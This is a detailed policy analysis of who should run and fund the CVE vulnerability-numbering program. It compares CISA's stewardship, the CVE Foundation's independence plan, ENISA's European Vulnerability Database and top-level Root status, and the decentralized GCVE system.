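CISA is asking for a larger role in CVE, but the agency has become smaller. Geller (2025) reported in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* that it had lost roughly 1,000 people by June 2025. Starks writes that budget cuts have led some experts to ask whether other organizations should take over CISA's stewardship of CVE.

The agency has also lost people who knew the program well. Cerkovnik's departure became public in October 2026, in DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*. Less than three months earlier, she was explaining CISA's position on the amendment, foreign participation and the AI pilot. Her successor may hold the same views, but foreign partners who had a working relationship with her will have to build a new one.

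CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director during President Trump's second term. In November the president nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at the software company Palantir. This was the second attempt to fill the post, and the nominee could struggle to win Senate confirmation, according to *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA* (Geller, 2026). *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) reports that LoSapio then avoided questions about those three subjects. Under the amendment, the CISA director would have chosen more than half of a full CVE Board.

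CISA's defenders can point to its plans to rebuild its staff. By June 2026 the agency was preparing to expand hiring (DiMolfetta, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*, 2026), and by September it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026). CVE also needs fewer of CISA's own staff than its importance suggests, because MITRE and the CNAs do most of the work. The program kept growing after the cuts, gaining about 70 CNAs between September 2025 and August 2026 and publishing more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by mid-September.

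The cuts therefore look like a small threat to the daily supply of records but a bigger one to the improvements CISA has promised. Agency staff have to supervise MITRE, define the quality measures, publish the results and negotiate with foreign partners. New staff could do that work, but the agency could hire hundreds of people without assigning any to CVE.

### Whether a law would secure the money

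A statute would not have guaranteed funding either. The defense bill is an authorization law, which can give an agency a task, but the money comes from separate appropriations laws. The amendment would have let CISA use any money Congress appropriated for CVE until it was spent, whereas most federal money expires. That provision would have had no effect if Congress appropriated none.

It would not have been a guarantee, but it could still have given CVE more protection than the program has now. During a shutdown like the one at DHS in 2026, money left over from an earlier year could have paid for the program while Congress argued about the new budget. A legal duty would also have made it harder for CISA to neglect the program quietly, because a congressional committee could have asked why the agency was not doing what the law required.

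The amendment would also have let CISA accept voluntary contributions from abroad, which could have reduced the program's dependence on Congress. Foreign governments would have had little control in return, since their officials could have held rotating seats on the Board only if CISA's director chose them.

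## The case for an independent body with several funders

The CVE Foundation, the Board members' nonprofit, wants to go further than the House amendment by taking the program out of any single government's control and making the United States one of many contributors.

### Who is behind the Foundation

The CVE Foundation's *Board of Directors* page lists Kent Landfield as chairman, Pete Allor as treasurer, Lisa Olson as secretary, and Jen Ellis and David Waltermire as directors. No public list of founders exists, though CSO Online identifies Allor as one. Olson works for Microsoft. All five were still on the CVE Board in August 2026, according to its minutes.

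The Institute for Security and Technology dates the group's formation to August 2024, before MITRE's letter, and attributes it partly to frustration with the program's secrecy. The CVE Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a loose group of volunteers who began urgent contingency planning after the letter.

In its launch statement, the CVE Foundation (2025) promised to eliminate a "single point of failure", meaning one part whose loss stops the whole system. MITRE runs CVE inside a federally funded research center. In a longer statement of goals published on 28 April, the CVE Foundation (2025) said only the US government can fund such a center, so a foreign ministry or a bank could not add to the money CISA provides.

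CISA has not fully answered this point. Nick Andersen said in September 2025 that extra funding would come mostly from international partners (Beard, 2025, *CISA looks to include international partnerships, governance changes to maintain CVE program*). But the House amendment included a special power to accept foreign contributions, which suggests CISA's existing authority to accept them is at least unclear.

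Money is only part of the complaint. The CVE Foundation's *Ensuring the Longevity of the CVE Program* (2025) calls funding "arguably the most readily solvable problem". The April statement objects that software services that should take a few months to build have taken years, and that the program still runs largely on email. The Foundation also points to 2016, when every request for a number went through MITRE and the backlog became a crisis. The Board then took a larger role and spread the work among CNAs, whose number grew from 23 to 453 by April 2025. That history counts in the directors' favor, but it also shows that the Board could bring about a major reform under US sponsorship.

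The Foundation promises a neutral governing structure, public accounts that compare spending with results, and mirrored servers around the world. Its April statement does not include voting rules, the number of seats for governments or users, or a limit on what one donor may give.

### Whether governments should pay without a vote

Many people outside the Foundation dislike the dependence on one sponsor. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites a warning by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law that "single-nation ownership" hinders global collaboration. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord wants governments around the world to share the cost.

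Chris Gibson heads FIRST, the global association of incident response teams. In a spring 2026 interview with Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*, he favors more diverse funding because it would remove the uncertainty that the scare created. CISA staff had told him categorically that the money was safe. He wants a single federated system in which national agencies join the existing program, as ENISA plans to do as a top-level Root, and he complains that the initiatives started in 2025 began to fragment the field. He does not ask for a new body, so his support for several funders is not support for the Foundation.

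The Institute for Security and Technology wants a new legal entity called the Global Vulnerability Catalog. Unlike the present board, its board would have real authority over the operator, a fixed size and set terms. Governments would supply much of the money, perhaps through dues tied to board seats, and would have a say in running the catalog.

Allor disagrees on that last point, saying in CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* that governments should contribute without getting "a veto or an override for everyone else". Nick Leiserson, who co-wrote the institute's proposal, answers in the same article that governments are the most likely source of fragmentation, because they can build rival systems if nobody gives them a role.

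Leiserson has the stronger argument, because a government that paid but had no vote would have about as little say as European governments have today without paying. Allor's worry is still reasonable, since a body in which each government could block decisions might never strip a state-backed CNA of its status. Giving governments a minority of seats and no individual veto would partly address both concerns.

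### The ICANN precedent

In its April statement, the Foundation cites several parts of the internet that began with US government money and later left government control. The closest parallel is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that maintains the master list of domain endings such as .org and allocates large blocks of internet addresses to regional registries.

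Until 2016 it did this under a contract with the US Commerce Department. When someone requested a change to the list of endings, ICANN checked it, the department authorized it, and the company Verisign entered it. The transfer removed the department's step.

The department had announced the plan in March 2014, on the condition that no other government or intergovernmental body would take its place. Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments then spent two years writing new rules. They moved the work to an ICANN affiliate and gave representative groups the power to remove ICANN's directors and reject its budgets. Four US states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge denied their request hours before the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

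Both cases involve a list that is useful because everyone uses the same one, and in both, foreign governments resented American control of it. The internet's master list did not split after the 2016 transfer, and the service kept running. The US government can evidently give up control of such a list safely, but the circumstances were much more favorable then.

| | Internet names and addresses, 2016 | CVE, late 2026 |
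|---|---|---|
| Operator | ICANN already did the work and kept it | MITRE does the work; the Foundation has never run the service |
| Sponsor's position | The Commerce Department proposed the transfer | CISA wants to keep leading the program |
| Money | Domain name companies paid fees; the government paid ICANN nothing under the contract | CISA pays for the central service |
| Hold over participants | Contracts with the companies that run and sell most domain endings | Program rules, with loss of CNA status as the final sanction |

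The most important difference is funding: ICANN lost only a supervisor in 2016, whereas an independent CVE would also lose its main source of income. It could not easily charge fees as ICANN does. Charging for each CVE ID would discourage volunteers who maintain free software from requesting one, and would give companies another reason to keep quiet about flaws they would rather not disclose. Charging for the data would end the free access that the Foundation and CISA both promise.

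ICANN also remained an American organization under American law, and so would the Foundation, which is incorporated in Washington State. In a post to a European network operators' mailing list two days after the launch, Surý (2025) doubted the wisdom of "swapping one US organization for a different US organization". The change would protect other countries from CISA's budget and contracting problems, but not from US courts or sanctions.

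### The name, the data and the contract

The data would be the easiest part to move. The program's terms of use let people copy and redistribute CVE records if they include MITRE's copyright notice. Ben Edwards of the security company Bitsight told CyberScoop that much of the program's infrastructure is open too, and that another organization could take over.

The right to use the CVE name is a harder problem. CVE and its logo are MITRE's registered trademarks, according to the CVE website. In a mailing-list thread titled *CISA vision for the CVE program* (Johansson, 2025), the open-source security specialist Josh Bressers accused the Foundation of violating the trademark and warned that a legal fight would quickly use up its money. Tom Alrich, who has championed the Foundation and advocates a different product-naming scheme, replied that the trademark would not be a "showstopper". A license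 from MITRE would settle the question, but MITRE has little reason to grant one against the wishes of the agency that pays it.

Alrich expected the Foundation to take over the contract and pay MITRE in CISA's place. This conflicts with the Foundation's argument that only the US government can fund the research center where MITRE does the work. MITRE would have to move CVE to another part of the company, or the Foundation would have to find another operator. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests its proposed catalog could eventually have its own staff or be put out to bid, but it wants the new board to settle in first.

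A complete handover would require at least:

- the right to use the CVE name
- control of the service through which CNAs reserve IDs and publish records
- the agreement of more than 530 CNAs and their Roots to new terms
- analysts to handle flaws that no other CNA covers, and people to settle disputes
- time for the NVD, foreign databases and scanner makers to connect to any new feed

Allor thinks this would be relatively easy because "CVE is just a namespace", a set of unique identifiers. Other experts told CyberScoop that they would want at least a year, and the institute prefers a slow transition to one that risks an interruption. The list itself is simple, as Allor says, but its identifiers stay unique only if one system assigns them. If the Foundation began issuing CVE numbers without the consent of CISA and MITRE, two organizations could give the same number to different flaws. The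 Foundation itself says fragmentation would be disastrous, so in practice it needs permission from CISA and MITRE, whose roles it wants to change.

### What it would cost each year

Allor told CyberScoop that the Foundation was working with a budget in the "low eight-figure" range, or somewhat more than $10 million. The same article reports a dispute over whether CISA spends $25 million or $60 million a year on the program. The higher figure is probably wrong as an annual cost, because it is close to the ceiling of MITRE's entire 23-month order. A range of $10 million to $30 million seems a sensible guess, but a better estimate would require CISA to publish the program's budget.

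Divided equally among 530 CNAs, $10 million comes to about $19,000 each. Microsoft could easily pay that, but many volunteer projects could not. The Foundation also wants an endowment, a fund that would pay for core services out of its investment returns. If it spent 4% of the fund a year, it would need $250 million to produce $10 million. Raising that much would take years, and the Foundation would depend on annual contributions until then.

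### Vendors who pay

CISA's main objection is that software makers would gain influence over a program they funded. For example, a large donor might press for more time before a Root can step in over a public flaw, or for a higher standard of proof.

The Institute for Security and Technology favors independence but sees a free-rider problem. A software company's contribution helps its competitors as much as itself, so each company has reason to let others pay. A contribution that did buy an advantage would be worse, since it would probably do so by distorting how the catalog treats that company's flaws. Companies that only use CVE data have less of a conflict of interest, but the institute doubts that they would contribute every year.

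ICANN is a cautionary example. It is funded by fees from the industry it oversees, and in 2019 it removed the price caps on .org domains, although most of the people who commented had opposed the change.

In reply, the Foundation proposes to mix grants, sponsorships and donations from many sources and to publish its accounts. Publishing them would help outsiders notice favoritism, but it would not stop a vendor that supplies a tenth of the budget from threatening to withdraw it. The institute goes further, proposing that industry money never be too concentrated or depend on any outcome, and that independent auditors check the catalog's neutrality. These safeguards would work best if governments paid most of the bill. That is another reason to doubt Allor's plan to deny governments a vote, since any that stayed away would leave the Foundation more dependent on vendors.

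### Discipline, lawsuits and steady money

A private body could discipline CNAs through its own rules, though critics may doubt it. The present program does so with no power to fine anyone. Under a policy the Board recently approved, it can remove inactive CNAs and reject their unused IDs, and a foundation could do the same. A foundation would have more trouble disciplining a large vendor, because someone else would have to write the vendor's records after its removal, and the vendor might also be a donor. The institute suggests a gentler method, making the submission system reject incomplete records from everyone.

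A less familiar risk is that a company could sue the organization that published a record it considers false and damaging. US courts sometimes extend the government's immunity to contractors that follow its instructions, so MITRE might have a defense that a private foundation would lack, though it is uncertain how far this would cover a disputed CVE record. The Foundation's statement of goals does not discuss the problem, although a budget for insurance and lawyers would be an obvious precaution. The added exposure would be limited, since most of the CNAs that write the records have no federal contract to protect them.

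The last objection is that donations are less steady than a government budget. Suppose five funders each pay a fifth of the budget, and each has a 5% chance of dropping out in any year. If their decisions are independent, there is a 23% chance of losing at least one, but almost no chance of losing all five. With a single funder, there is a 5% chance of losing everything. Several funders would mean more frequent shortfalls but far fewer complete stops, and a reserve worth a fifth of the annual budget could cover one departure for a year. The advantage shrinks if funders tend to leave together, for example in a recession or after a quarrel over the rules.

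### The promised money

No public documents support the claims about committed funding. In August 2025 Alrich wrote on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, that the Foundation would quite likely take over the MITRE contract the following March. In September, without naming any funders, he told the mailing list that the Foundation already had "more than enough funds committed", some from governments, to pay for the whole contract.

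Allor's account that autumn was more modest. One backer was waiting for a second to come forward publicly, and Allor expected national governments, a regional government body and private companies to follow "within weeks, not months" after that. There is no public sign that any of them did. Early in 2026 Alrich repeated the claim of ample funding on Energy Central, but conceded that CISA would probably keep the contract. Donors may have had good reasons to stay anonymous while CISA was opposing the plan. But the body criticizes CISA and MITRE for secrecy about money, so it can hardly expect outsiders to take its own finances on trust. Bressers called it "misleading, enigmatic, and evasive".

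The Foundation has accomplished little beyond organizing itself. It met CISA on 24 April 2025 and described the talks as positive, Inside Cybersecurity reported. By June it had a website and had named its directors, and its application for tax-exempt status was in its final stages, according to its *Join us in strengthening the future of CVE* (2025). When CISA rejected privatization that September, the Foundation replied on LinkedIn that it and CISA had "compatible goals", according to The Record.

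After CISA secured the program's funding in March 2026, the Foundation began to reconsider its plans. "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" Allor asked CSO Online. The Board's August agenda covered AI companies, a workshop and inactive CNAs, but not a handover. Proposals for deeper reform have continued since the Foundation's bid for the contract ended. In October 2026, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, offered NIST four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

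## The case for European capacity

The European Union has a legal mandate and a working service, neither of which the CVE Foundation ever obtained. Its aims are also more modest than the foundation's. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a European database alongside the CVE Program and has gradually taken on more work within the program, without trying to take control of it from CISA and MITRE.

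### A mandate from 2022

The EU's NIS 2 Directive requires ENISA to develop and maintain the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD). The database opened on 13 May 2025, four weeks after MITRE's warning, and it looked like a response. That evening a member of a security mailing list recommended the site "given all the shenanigans with MITRE and CVE". Solar Designer (2025), in *EU Vulnerability Database*, replied by posting the site's "about" page, which gives the directive as the database's origin.

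NIS 2, the EU's baseline law on managing cybersecurity risks and reporting incidents, dates from December 2022, more than two years before the scare. ENISA announced the database in June 2024, so the scare cannot have caused the project, although the directive's preamble does mention resilience in case similar services are interrupted.

The timing of the trial version probably encouraged the mistaken story. The trial version appeared in mid-April 2025, amid the uncertainty over MITRE's contract, according to CyberMaterial's *New EU Vulnerability Database Launched* (2025). ENISA could not have built the database in a week, and although it may have hurried the opening by a few days, there is no sign that it did.

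The EU also had more routine reasons for creating its own database. The European Commission's *EU launches a European vulnerability database to boost its digital security* (2025) presents the EUVD as a way to help organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health manage vulnerabilities and supplier risks, as NIS 2 requires. The database was also meant to support the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, said it would let Europeans protect themselves with "greater efficiency and autonomy".

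EU law requires ENISA to maintain the EUVD, whereas no US law specifically requires CISA to run the CVE Program. This gives the EUVD legal protection that CVE lacks, but it does not guarantee that ENISA will have enough staff to do the job well.

### What goes into an entry

The EUVD gets most of its information from other sources. According to ENISA's *Consult the European Vulnerability Database to enhance your digital security*, the database automatically imports CVE data, software makers' advisories, and CISA's KEV catalog of exploited flaws. Europe's national response teams (CSIRTs) contribute alerts and advice. Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program, helps connect information about the same flaw across sources.

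Each flaw gets an EUVD identifier, with the CVE ID beside it where one exists. An entry may include a description, the affected products and versions, the severity, how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and any fixes or official guidance. Visitors can choose among three views:

- critical flaws
- flaws that attackers have exploited
- flaws whose disclosure European CSIRTs have coordinated

The exploitation status and the advice from CSIRTs are the main additions to an ordinary CVE record. The third view is the most distinctively European, because the teams behind it deal directly with the finder of a vulnerability and the maker of the affected product.

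React2Shell, the flaw in Meta's React library, shows how much of this material is American. The table lists what ENISA's sources provided about it.

| Information | Source | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| EUVD identifier | ENISA | European |
| CVE ID | CVE Program, through Meta | US-funded numbering system |
| Description, score, weakness type and affected packages | Meta's CVE record | US company, through a US-funded service |
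| Fix | React's announcement | The software's own developers |
| Evidence of attacks | CISA's catalog and ENISA's own list | One American, one European |
| Advice for defenders | CERT-EU's advisory | European, relying on React's announcement |

Meta and the React team supplied almost all the technical content. US taxpayers paid only for the system that kept the record's number unique and delivered the record to everyone. If that system had been down, Meta would still have known which versions were vulnerable and wanted to tell its users.

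Europe could therefore get much of the same information directly from software makers. ENISA encourages them to publish advisories in CSAF, a standard format that software can read automatically. These advisories could reach the EUVD without passing through MITRE. If a maker published only a web page, ENISA's staff would have to extract the details by hand.

ENISA does not mention the CPE product names that NIST adds when it describes the EUVD. Based on that description, the European database is a partial substitute for the CVE list but does not replace NIST's work.

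### ENISA's rise inside the program

ENISA became a CNA in January 2024, with a narrow scope. It could assign CVE IDs to flaws that EU CSIRTs discovered, and to flaws that others reported to those teams if no other CNA covered the product.

In November 2025 ENISA became a Root in the CVE Program. ENISA's *Stepping up our role in Vulnerability Management* lists Spain's INCIBE-CERT, the Thales Group and CERT@VDE as organizations in the EU that were already Roots. ENISA's scope was broader, covering EU authorities, member states, their CSIRTs and partner organizations. Existing CNAs could choose whether to move to ENISA. The CVE Program announced at the time that ENISA was under MITRE's top-level Root.

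ENISA reported that by August 2026 it had 20 CNAs under it, 12 that it had brought into the program and eight that it had taken over from MITRE. In May it had brought in four and taken over seven. The newcomers include NATO's communications agency and AISLE, a company that uses AI in security work, so the group extends beyond EU institutions and ordinary software makers.

Becoming a CNA has practical advantages that have little to do with sovereignty. XWiki, a French maker of free software, used to request its CVE IDs from another CNA, and the delays made it harder to publish fixes and warnings together. It has assigned its own since 2 December 2026 (LorinaB, 2026, *XWiki et CryptPad*). Passbolt, which makes a password manager, joined the same week and also expects to depend less on another organization when it prepares a disclosure. Both could have had this benefit under an American Root,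 but ENISA contributed by recruiting and training CNAs that might not otherwise have joined.

Europe's share of the program is still modest. In April 2026 it had 83 of the 502 CNAs, or 16.5%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*. In August, Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who heads ENISA's vulnerability services, put the share at about a fifth. The program had more than 530 CNAs by then, so a fifth would be at least 106, or 23 more than in April, but ENISA had added only 12 since becoming a Root. Other Roots may have recruited some too, but it is safer to put Europe's share between a sixth and a fifth.

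ENISA also supervised only 20 CNAs in August, at most a quarter of the European total. Carvalho would not call Europe underrepresented, since its software market is smaller than America's, but wants more European members. ENISA's priority is to make every national response team in Europe a CNA.

### A third top-level Root

Carvalho said in April 2026 that CISA was already preparing ENISA to become a top-level Root, and hoped the process would finish in 2026 or early 2027. No organization had gone through the process before, because CISA and MITRE had been top-level Roots from the start. Government Executive reported that Carvalho repeated the aim at the Black Hat conference in August, describing a federation in which organizations in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions would each oversee nearby CNAs.

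ENISA has now received the status, according to *全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 that relays a report by SC Media. If the report is right, this is the most important transfer of authority in the program since the scare. It also supports CISA's claim that it wants a more international program, because CISA helped ENISA get the status.

The new rank should bring a seat on the CVE Board. Johannes Kaspar Clos, who works on ENISA's CVE services, told Infosecurity Magazine in April that the Board had no European representatives and that a top-level Root would get a seat. ENISA could then argue directly for better records, or for a say in the rules its own CNAs must follow.

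Three parties jointly govern the top of the hierarchy, but 商傳媒's description of the result as joint governance could mislead readers about the whole program. One more voice on a 24-seat Board would not give Europe control. ENISA has gained influence over how the program assigns numbers, but not a way to keep the service running without the Americans.

### How independent Europe wants to be

Some European organizations want to rely less on the United States. DIVD, a Dutch group that finds and reports vulnerabilities, moved from MITRE's Root to ENISA's. DIVD's *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* describes a good relationship with MITRE but says US budget cuts and changing priorities have shown the danger of relying on "one organisation in one country". DIVD wants Europe to take responsibility for its own digital resilience.

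The concern is sound, but the move did less to address it than the announcement suggests. Although DIVD changed its supervisor, it still gets its numbers from the CVE Program and publishes through the same central service, so a lapse in the US contract would still stop its records. The benefit is longer-term, as each CNA that moves gives ENISA more experience and a stronger claim to be consulted.

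ENISA presents its own plans more cautiously. In August, Carvalho stressed that the EUVD relies on CVE IDs and does not compete with them. Even CIRCL, the team behind the more decentralized GCVE, became a CNA under ENISA in May 2026. CIRCL (2026) said the role would help defenders use a common, globally recognized reference.

This caution leaves the EUVD open to the criticism that it just mirrors American data, which is largely fair in terms of volume. By late June 2025, about six weeks after the database opened, the Indian security firm ARPSyndicate was tracking more than 248,000 vulnerabilities in it. ENISA's staff and the CSIRTs could not have researched that many in six weeks, so nearly all the entries must have come from existing sources.

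But a mirror would not contain the advice of European response teams or the flaws they coordinate. ENISA also judges for itself which flaws are being exploited. RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup*, a site built on the same software as the EUVD, lists ENISA's catalog of exploited flaws separately from CISA's. These are small additions to a very large collection, but they may be disproportionately useful, because a defender with hundreds of open alerts most needs to know which flaws attackers are using.

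When the database opened, industry professionals expected it to be useful only if ENISA maintained it properly, according to SecurityWeek's *EU Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Launches European Vulnerability Database*. An out-of-date database can be worse than none, because a company that searches it and finds nothing may conclude that it is safe.

### If CVE numbering stopped tomorrow

The best measure of European capacity is what the EUVD could do without the CVE Program. The estimates below assume that the central service stops issuing numbers and accepting records, while ENISA, the software makers and the CSIRTs keep working. They also assume the 2026 rate of about 260 new CVE records a day and no special preparation by ENISA.

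| EUVD function | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up older flaws | Works | Works, with some corrections missing | Works, but entries are increasingly out of date |
| New entries from CVE records | About 260 missing | Nearly 8,000 missing | About 95,000 missing |
| Flaws coordinated in Europe | Works with reserved CVE IDs | Works, increasingly with EUVD identifiers | Works if the CSIRTs agree on numbering rules |
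| Exploited flaws | Works | Reliable for old flaws, patchy for new ones | Depends mainly on ENISA's own evidence |
| Critical flaws | Works for existing entries | Misses many new flaws | As complete as the makers' own advisories |

On the first day, few users would notice. A flaw as serious as React2Shell would probably still get an entry, because the software's makers would announce it, CSIRTs would issue warnings and someone at ENISA could enter the details by hand. Less famous flaws would disappear from view first. Most of the 260 flaws published on an ordinary day get no news coverage, yet some of them affect products that a hospital or a power company uses.

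After a month, naming would become a serious problem. CNAs would start to run out of reserved IDs, and two makers might describe the same flaw in a shared component without a common number. Many times a day, ENISA would have to work out whether to create one entry or two, often without access to the code. React2Shell nearly ended up with two CVE IDs even when the system was working.

Exploited flaws would also be harder to track, because CISA's catalog and ENISA's list both use CVE numbers. ENISA could switch to EUVD identifiers, but defenders would then need to match those to the identifiers their scanners use. ENISA would still have European sources of evidence. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report exploited flaws to EU response teams through a separate platform, as Markovic (2026) describes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited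 vulnerabilities*.

Over a year, Europe's ability to cope would depend on staffing. Carvalho described ENISA's group in April as "a very small team", without giving a number, and said it was hiring. As a rough comparison, the records that US taxpayers fund directly came to about 87 a week in the six months to mid-September 2025. If Europe had to take over a share of that work equal to its share of CNAs, it would need to produce around 15 to 17 records a week. A small team could probably manage that with help from the national CSIRTs.

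Replacing the program for the whole world would be far harder. More than four-fifths of CNAs are outside Europe, and ENISA has no authority to make them use its identifiers. Without their cooperation, its database would cover European products fairly well but miss many of the American and Asian ones that Europeans use. Europe could reasonably hope to keep an emergency service going for its own software, but it is nowhere near able to run the global system alone.

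Some preparation would cost little. ENISA could ask the CNAs under its Root to send it a copy of each record directly. It could also keep a reserve of CVE IDs for emergencies, as the company VulnCheck did in April 2025. There would be less manual work if more makers published in CSAF. None of this would require breaking with the CVE Program.

Carvalho's federation of regional Roots would not be enough for a lasting backup, because it would spread the supervision of CNAs but leave one central service to issue the numbers. Europe would also need a second service that could take over issuing them, and an agreement on who could activate it. If both services issued numbers during a dispute or a partial failure, they could give the same flaw two different numbers.

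## Do several databases split the record or protect it?

Before CVE, a security team with two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. The 1999 paper that proposed CVE, which the Institute for Security and Technology quotes, gives the example of a 1991 weakness in NFS, a system for sharing files between computers. One scanner company called it "nfs-guess" and another called it "NFS file handle guessing check". A public advisory covered it with other flaws, under a title about patches for Sun's operating system. Only an expert who read all three descriptions could tell that they overlapped.

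Critics of new databases fear a return to those days. The institute argues that if governments and companies lose faith in the CVE Program, they will start numbering flaws separately, and defenders will have to translate between the systems. Andersen, speaking for CISA, makes the same case, saying that defenders everywhere must work from "the same map". Supporters of new databases point to April 2025, when a single late contract could have stopped new records for everyone.

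The critics worry about how many names a flaw has, while the supporters worry about how many organizations can keep publishing if one stops. A system could have many publishers and still use one name per flaw, but that depends on how well the databases can match their entries.

### One flaw, six labels

Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the logging component Log4j, has an entry in every major database.

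| Database | Identifier for Log4Shell |
|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2021-44228 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GHSA-jfh8-c2jp-5v3q |
| EUVD | An EUVD number, shown beside the CVE ID |
| CNVD (China) | CNVD-2021-95914 |
| CNNVD (China) | CNNVD-202112-799 |
| GCVE | GCVE-0-2021-44228 |

Nobody could work out the GitHub number or either Chinese number from the CVE ID, so a program needs a list of cross-references to match them, and somebody has to create each entry. A common identifier keeps that list short. If 25 databases all cite CVE IDs, each needs one link per flaw. Without a common identifier, there would be 300 pairs of databases to match.

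The matching can still go wrong. Log4j's first fix, version 2.15.0, was incomplete, and the remaining flaw got its own number, CVE-2021-45046. If a database had merged the two flaws into one entry, a company could have installed 2.15.0, closed the alert and remained exposed.

The opposite mistake is to give one flaw two numbers, as almost happened with React2Shell. Teams then waste time on duplicate alerts, and a team that tracks one number may miss evidence of attacks filed under the other.

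Even a perfect match between flaws does not identify the affected software. The three names for Log4j that Mandl and Mandl compare differ in an important detail:

- log4j-core-2.14.1.jar, the file on disk
- org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core:2.14.1, the package in the Maven catalogue for Java developers
- apache:log4j:2.14.1, the core of its CPE name

The CPE name leaves out "core", the part of Log4j that contained the flaw. A scanner that matches on the CPE name may raise an alert for a program that uses only a harmless part of Log4j. Sharing CVE IDs does not help with this problem.

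### Mirrors, federations and independent issuers

The existing systems follow three designs, which differ mainly in who may issue a number and what happens when two issuers describe the same flaw.

| Design | Who issues numbers | If two issuers describe one flaw | If the central service stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, such as the EUVD | The CVE Program, though the mirror may add its own label | The mirror follows the CVE Program's decision | No new CVE records to copy |
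| Federation, such as the CVE Program | More than 530 CNAs under common rules | The program keeps one number and rejects the other | CNAs can use reserved IDs until they run out |
| Decentralized numbering, such as GCVE | Each issuer, in its own range | Both numbers stand, ideally with a link between them | Issuers continue, but no new ones can join |

A mirror is the least likely to split the record. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) examined the EUVD's 1,510 entries for exploited flaws and 1,291 entries for flaws coordinated in Europe. Every one had a CVE ID, and 325 also had a GitHub number. The study did not cover the rest of the database, but Europeans add the most to these entries and still kept the common identifier.

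In a federation, many organizations share the work but follow one rule. ENISA's *Another step forward towards responsible vulnerability disclosure in Europe* gives that rule as one CVE record for each vulnerability. The rule requires an authority that can reject duplicates and settle disputes, and GCVE has no such authority.

### How GCVE works

CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, announced GCVE on 16 April 2025, the day after MITRE's warning. Its stated reasons went beyond the warning. In *Global CVE Allocation System*, a presentation for CIRCL, Dulaunoy (2025) explained that some publishers can find the CVE Program's procedures difficult and needed a simpler way to get numbers.

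The mechanism has four steps, which Dulaunoy (2026), in *GCVE*, describes in detail:

1. CIRCL gives each approved issuer a number of its own and lists the issuer in a public directory. A digital signature lets users check that nobody has tampered with the file.
2. The issuer numbers its own records as it likes. It does not need to reserve a block of numbers or ask permission for each one.
3. The issuer publishes the records on its own website, either as a file or through an interface that other programs can query.
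4. Users download the directory, check the signature, choose which issuers they trust and collect those issuers' records.

VulDB, a vulnerability database that issues both CVE and GCVE numbers, is GCVE issuer 100. Its entry VDB-305076 becomes GCVE-100-305076, according to VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System*. GCVE reserves issuer 0 for the CVE Program, so every CVE ID already has a GCVE form.

Every GCVE identifier includes the issuer's own number, so two issuers cannot accidentally use the same identifier, though they can assign different ones to the same flaw. GCVE says this is intentional, because issuers may disagree about a flaw or have different information to add. It asks them to link related records and offers labels for the links, including "equal", "subset", "superset", "overlap" and "opposes".

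Links between records in different databases need accurate labels. An entry covering both Log4j flaws should be marked as a superset of each CVE record. If someone marks it "equal" to both, a program that follows the links will treat the two flaws as the same, and other databases that import the links will repeat the mistake.

Nobody at GCVE makes a final ruling on such disagreements. This helps a researcher whose report a software maker rejects, because the researcher's record and the maker's denial can both stay public. But each user then has to decide whom to believe. A national response team may have the staff for that, but a small hospital probably doesn't.

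Dulaunoy acknowledges that independent issuers could publish poor or malicious records, and suggests that databases let users block sources they do not trust. The paper lists as future work better guidance on duplicates and studies comparing GCVE's speed, coverage and error rate with those of centralized systems. Without those studies, the claim that decentralized numbering produces a better record is untested.

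### How independent GCVE is

Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Welcome Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration Launch* quotes GCVE's aim to "reduce single points of failure". The project has reduced them, but CIRCL still runs the directory and maintains the main software. According to VulDB, the European Union and CIRCL fund the project. CyberScoop's *GCVE launches as a decentralized system for tracking software vulnerabilities* reports that the EUVD also uses CIRCL's software. A serious bug in that software could therefore affect both European systems at once.

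Still, losing CIRCL would do less immediate damage than losing the central service that every CNA depends on. Existing issuers would keep their ranges and could still publish from their own sites. Anyone could keep a copy of the directory, but someone else would have to sign new versions.

### Adoption in 2026

GCVE says it opened a public database in January 2026 that combines more than 25 sources, and in February added a way for separate copies of the software to exchange data. GCVE (2026) also counted seven new issuers between June and August. Six are outside organizations, including the Linux company SUSE, the Exim mail server project and an Australian group that shares security information. The seventh is a range for the project's own use.

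Those figures do not show how many flaws have a GCVE number but no CVE ID, which would be the best measure of fragmentation. Several issuers belong to both systems. VulnCheck joined GCVE in January, according to GCVE's registry, and GCVE added the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation in May. Both are also CNAs. Such organizations can give a flaw a CVE ID and also publish it through GCVE.

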